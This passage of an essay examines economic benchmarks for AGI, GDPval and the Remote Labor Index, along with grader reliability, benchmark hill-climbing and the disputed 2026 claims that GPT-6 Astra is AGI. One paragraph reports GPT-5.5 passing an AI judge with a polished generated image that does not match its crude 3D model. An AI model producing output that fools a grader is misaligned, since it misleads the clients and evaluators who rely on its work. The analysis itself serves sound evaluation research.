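| Best score in February 2026 | 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro) | 4% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Latest best score | 84.9% (GPT-5.5) | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5) |

The February scores come from Brand and Burnham's (2026) review for Epoch AI, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* The latest GDPval score comes from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5*. The latest Remote Labor Index score, from July 2026, comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

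GDPval's graders worked in the occupation each task came from, and each comparison took them over an hour on average. They didn't know which work came from AI, though they could sometimes guess, since one model occasionally referred to itself by name. Two graders agreed 71% of the time. A definition that required AI to beat professionals on most of these tasks would have counted GPT-5.2 Pro as AGI in February 2026, when graders preferred its work to the professional's in 60% of comparisons and called another 14% a tie.

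The Remote Labor Index used three evaluators for each project and took the majority view. Mazeika and colleagues report 94.4% agreement between evaluators, but agreement would be high even by chance because nearly every project failed. Two people who each approved 3% of the projects at random would agree about 94% of the time. The early failures were often obvious, however. Some AI systems delivered damaged files, and one sent an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes.

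### Why the same model scored 85% and 6%

GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% on GDPval and 6.3% on the Remote Labor Index, probably in large part because the two tests cover different kinds of work. Brand and Burnham note that the Remote Labor Index includes only work that evaluators can judge by looking or listening, so it has a lot of design and video, where models are weaker. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, which language models do well. The first successes on the Remote Labor Index included sound effects, logos, reports and code for interactive charts.

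In the July results, models succeeded at least as often on projects that had taken people a long time as on shorter ones. Brand and Burnham also thought the longer projects helped to explain the low scores, which these results make doubtful. AI can finish in minutes some digital art or code that would take a person hours, but it fails at some tasks a professional does quickly, such as writing down the notes played in a recording.

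A project may also have several parts that all have to be good. The earbuds project requires a 3D model and five animations. If an AI model had an independent 80% chance of getting each part right, it would get all six right only about 26% of the time. A GDPval task more often requires a single report or spreadsheet.

The software was another problem, especially at first. In the early tests of the Remote Labor Index, models had one hour and a computer without many of the programs they needed. By July they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second AI agent that criticised the work before submission. The best score rose from 4% to 15.8% in about five months, but nobody can say how much of the rise came from better models rather than the new setup. Claude Fable 5 also had a larger budget than the other models because it cost more to run.

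Both scores can be accurate for the work they cover, so the share of "economically valuable work" that GPT-5.5 can do depends on the mix of tasks counted. If 80% of the work resembles GDPval and 20% resembles the Remote Labor Index, the combined score is 69%. With the proportions reversed, it is 22%. GPT-5.5 would therefore pass a 50% threshold with the first mix and fail it with the second. Neither test covers physical work or jobs that involve dealing with clients.

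The result also depends on whether you count projects or dollars. When the Remote Labor Index launched, Manus completed 2.5% of its projects but earned only $1,720 of the $143,991 that people had charged for all of them, or 1.2%, because it succeeded mostly on cheaper projects.

### Climbing a test of work

Developers can train for these tests much as they do for others. Anyone can download the 220 public GDPval tasks, and a developer can pay professionals to write thousands more like them. OpenAI says it gave GPT-6 Astra "targeted training for professional environments". That isn't evidence that OpenAI trained it on GDPval, and such training may be what customers want. The Remote Labor Index is better protected because 230 of its projects are private, but a developer could still buy similar work from freelancers.

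Patwardhan and colleagues showed how easily instructions can raise a score. They told GPT-5 to check its work carefully, look at its documents as images and avoid unusual characters. Graders then preferred its work about five percentage points more often. The instructions also removed black squares that had spoiled more than half of its PDF files. A real client would want those squares removed too, so this hill-climbing made the work better.

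Graders may also reward appearance more than a client should. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* reports that Claude Opus 4.1 won 14% of comparisons on plain-text tasks, but 46% on tasks that called for a PDF and 48% on tasks that called for a presentation. Attractive formatting may have influenced the graders, but the plain-text tasks came from different occupations, so they may have been harder for the model. Researchers could separate the two explanations by asking graders to compare the same content with and without formatting.

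AI judges are easier to mislead than human ones. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it to match human decisions on earlier models. The judge then approved 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times the share that human judges approved. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom, made with an image generator, and a crude 3D model that didn't match it. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice the mismatch. Training a model to satisfy such a judge could easily produce more fake pictures. The judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it is much safer for comparing models than for deciding whether one has passed a threshold.

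Artificial Analysis runs the version of GDPval that developers now tend to cite, and it also uses AI judges. The table in OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) gives ratings from this version, but OpenAI's launch tables for GPT-6 Astra don't include GDPval. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the judges compare models with each other, and the rating of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is fixed at 1,600. Artificial Analysis puts Claude Opus 5.5 first with 1,866, which implies that it would beat the DeepSeek model about 82% of the time. Such ratings can keep rising after models overtake people, but they no longer show how a model compares with a professional.

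Both tests also leave out much of what makes a job difficult. A model gets all the information it needs at the start and delivers its work once. It doesn't have to find out what the client wants, deal with a colleague or revise a draft after criticism. Patwardhan and colleagues found that performance fell when they gave a model less background. A developer could therefore bring a model's score close to 100% by perfecting its work on one-off assignments, while making little progress on the rest of the job.

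Brand and Burnham compare the tests with SWE-bench Verified in this respect. They expect very high scores to mean that people spend less time doing tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking. That would be a large change in office work, but people would still do much of it.

### Counting money instead of tasks

Another option is to measure AI's effect on profits, wages or economic output instead of testing it. A developer can't earn $100 billion in profits by having its model memorise test answers, because customers have to keep paying. Economic results are therefore much harder to game than a benchmark, although a company can still raise its profits with good marketing or by making it difficult to switch to a rival.

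Economic results are also slow to appear. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that electricity, aircraft and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy, because businesses had to change their methods and governments their rules. A definition based on economic output might therefore not be met until long after AGI arrived. It could also give credit for technology that doesn't help, such as the mammogram software that Medicare subsidised. Economic results are good evidence of deployment value, but they depend on everything that affects whether people use a system, as well as on its ability.

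Mazeika and colleagues propose a measure between the two, which they call "autoflation". It is the percentage by which the cost of a fixed set of projects would fall if clients used AI whenever it could do acceptable work more cheaply. Suppose three projects cost $100, $200 and $700 when people do them, and AI can do only the first, for $10. The total falls from $1,000 to $910, so autoflation is 9%. Autoflation doesn't depend on whether anyone has adopted AI yet, but it leaves out the cost of checking the work. That cost matters when most of the work is unusable, and Claude Fable 5's work was still unusable on 84% of projects.

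Mazeika and colleagues also answer Marcus's objection that economic definitions have little to do with generality. When calculators replaced people who did arithmetic for a living, those people could learn other jobs, but the calculators couldn't. An AI that could do all current remote work without having been narrowly trained for it would probably have the general abilities to learn new jobs as they appeared. This is plausible, but only if the AI wasn't narrowly trained for the work, and a score alone doesn't show whether it was.

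### September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and announced, "Welcome to the AGI era" (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in an interview, "For me personally, I do think we're there." On 6 September Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". Nvidia is a major partner of OpenAI, so both men had a commercial interest in the claim.

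The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), published a few days later by an association of AGI researchers, notes that neither man named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. The society compared Astra with a long list of tests that researchers had proposed. Astra had strong results on some of them, including ARC-AGI-3. The society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game. Nobody had directly tested Astra on several other abilities proposed as part of general intelligence.

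The society also warned against crediting Astra with other systems' work. OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations came the same month from a more capable internal model, and Astra only helped to formalise and check it. Aguirre's requirement that a single system meet every condition on the Metaculus checklist guards against the same mistake.

OpenAI's charter would have been an obvious standard to use. In Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here. Experts disagree*, Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney said that OpenAI's own definitions exposed "serious flaws" in the claims about Astra. The launch results don't settle whether Astra meets the charter's standard. It scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks in 55 fields, but OpenAI's table gives no human score for comparison. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales said he was confident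 that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. One odd failure would be enough to prove him right, and a system could have such failures and still do most jobs.

Marcus replied that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester, a consultancy, accused Marcus of moving the goalposts, because he had helped write the Hendrycks definition and now cited ten tasks from a bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. Marcus and Brundage had agreed that success on at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. Forrester considers several of the tasks closer to superintelligence than to AGI, a reasonable complaint about their difficulty. Marcus was using two standards at once, but neither was new. He had been proposing tasks of this kind for years. He has put forward understanding complex discourse as a challenge for AGI since 2014, and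 a bet he later offered Elon Musk included understanding films and cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen.

### The case for dropping the term

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues had argued in a 2025 paper that researchers should stop treating AGI as the main goal of their field. One problem they describe is an "illusion of consensus", in which people use the same word and assume they share a goal. The dispute fits this description, because Brockman, Huang, Walsh and Marcus could argue about whether AGI had arrived without first agreeing on what would count.

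Blili-Hamelin and colleagues make two other points that apply to both wider tests and tests of work. The first is that a definition of AGI includes judgements about what matters, even when it looks purely technical. Giving hearing the same weight as reasoning is such a judgement, and so is counting only work that earns money. The second is that the promise of a general system encourages researchers to put off difficult decisions about what the system is for and who should benefit. They call this "generality debt", by analogy with the extra work programmers create for themselves by taking shortcuts.

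Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that researchers pursue many specific goals, accept different approaches to them, and involve more disciplines and communities in choosing them. If the field needs a unifying goal, they suggest "supporting and benefiting human beings", which would be even harder to test than AGI. The successes with protein structure and hurricane forecasts support the advice to pursue specific goals, since each came from a specific goal with a clear measure of success. But specific goals don't prevent hill-climbing, as SWE-bench Verified showed.

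A list of specific goals would also leave out the question of whether one system can do many different jobs, which the term AGI, for all its faults, does raise. A benchmark or a trial can help an employer find out whether a system can do a particular job. But a worker deciding whether to retrain needs to know whether the same system will soon be able to do the new job too.
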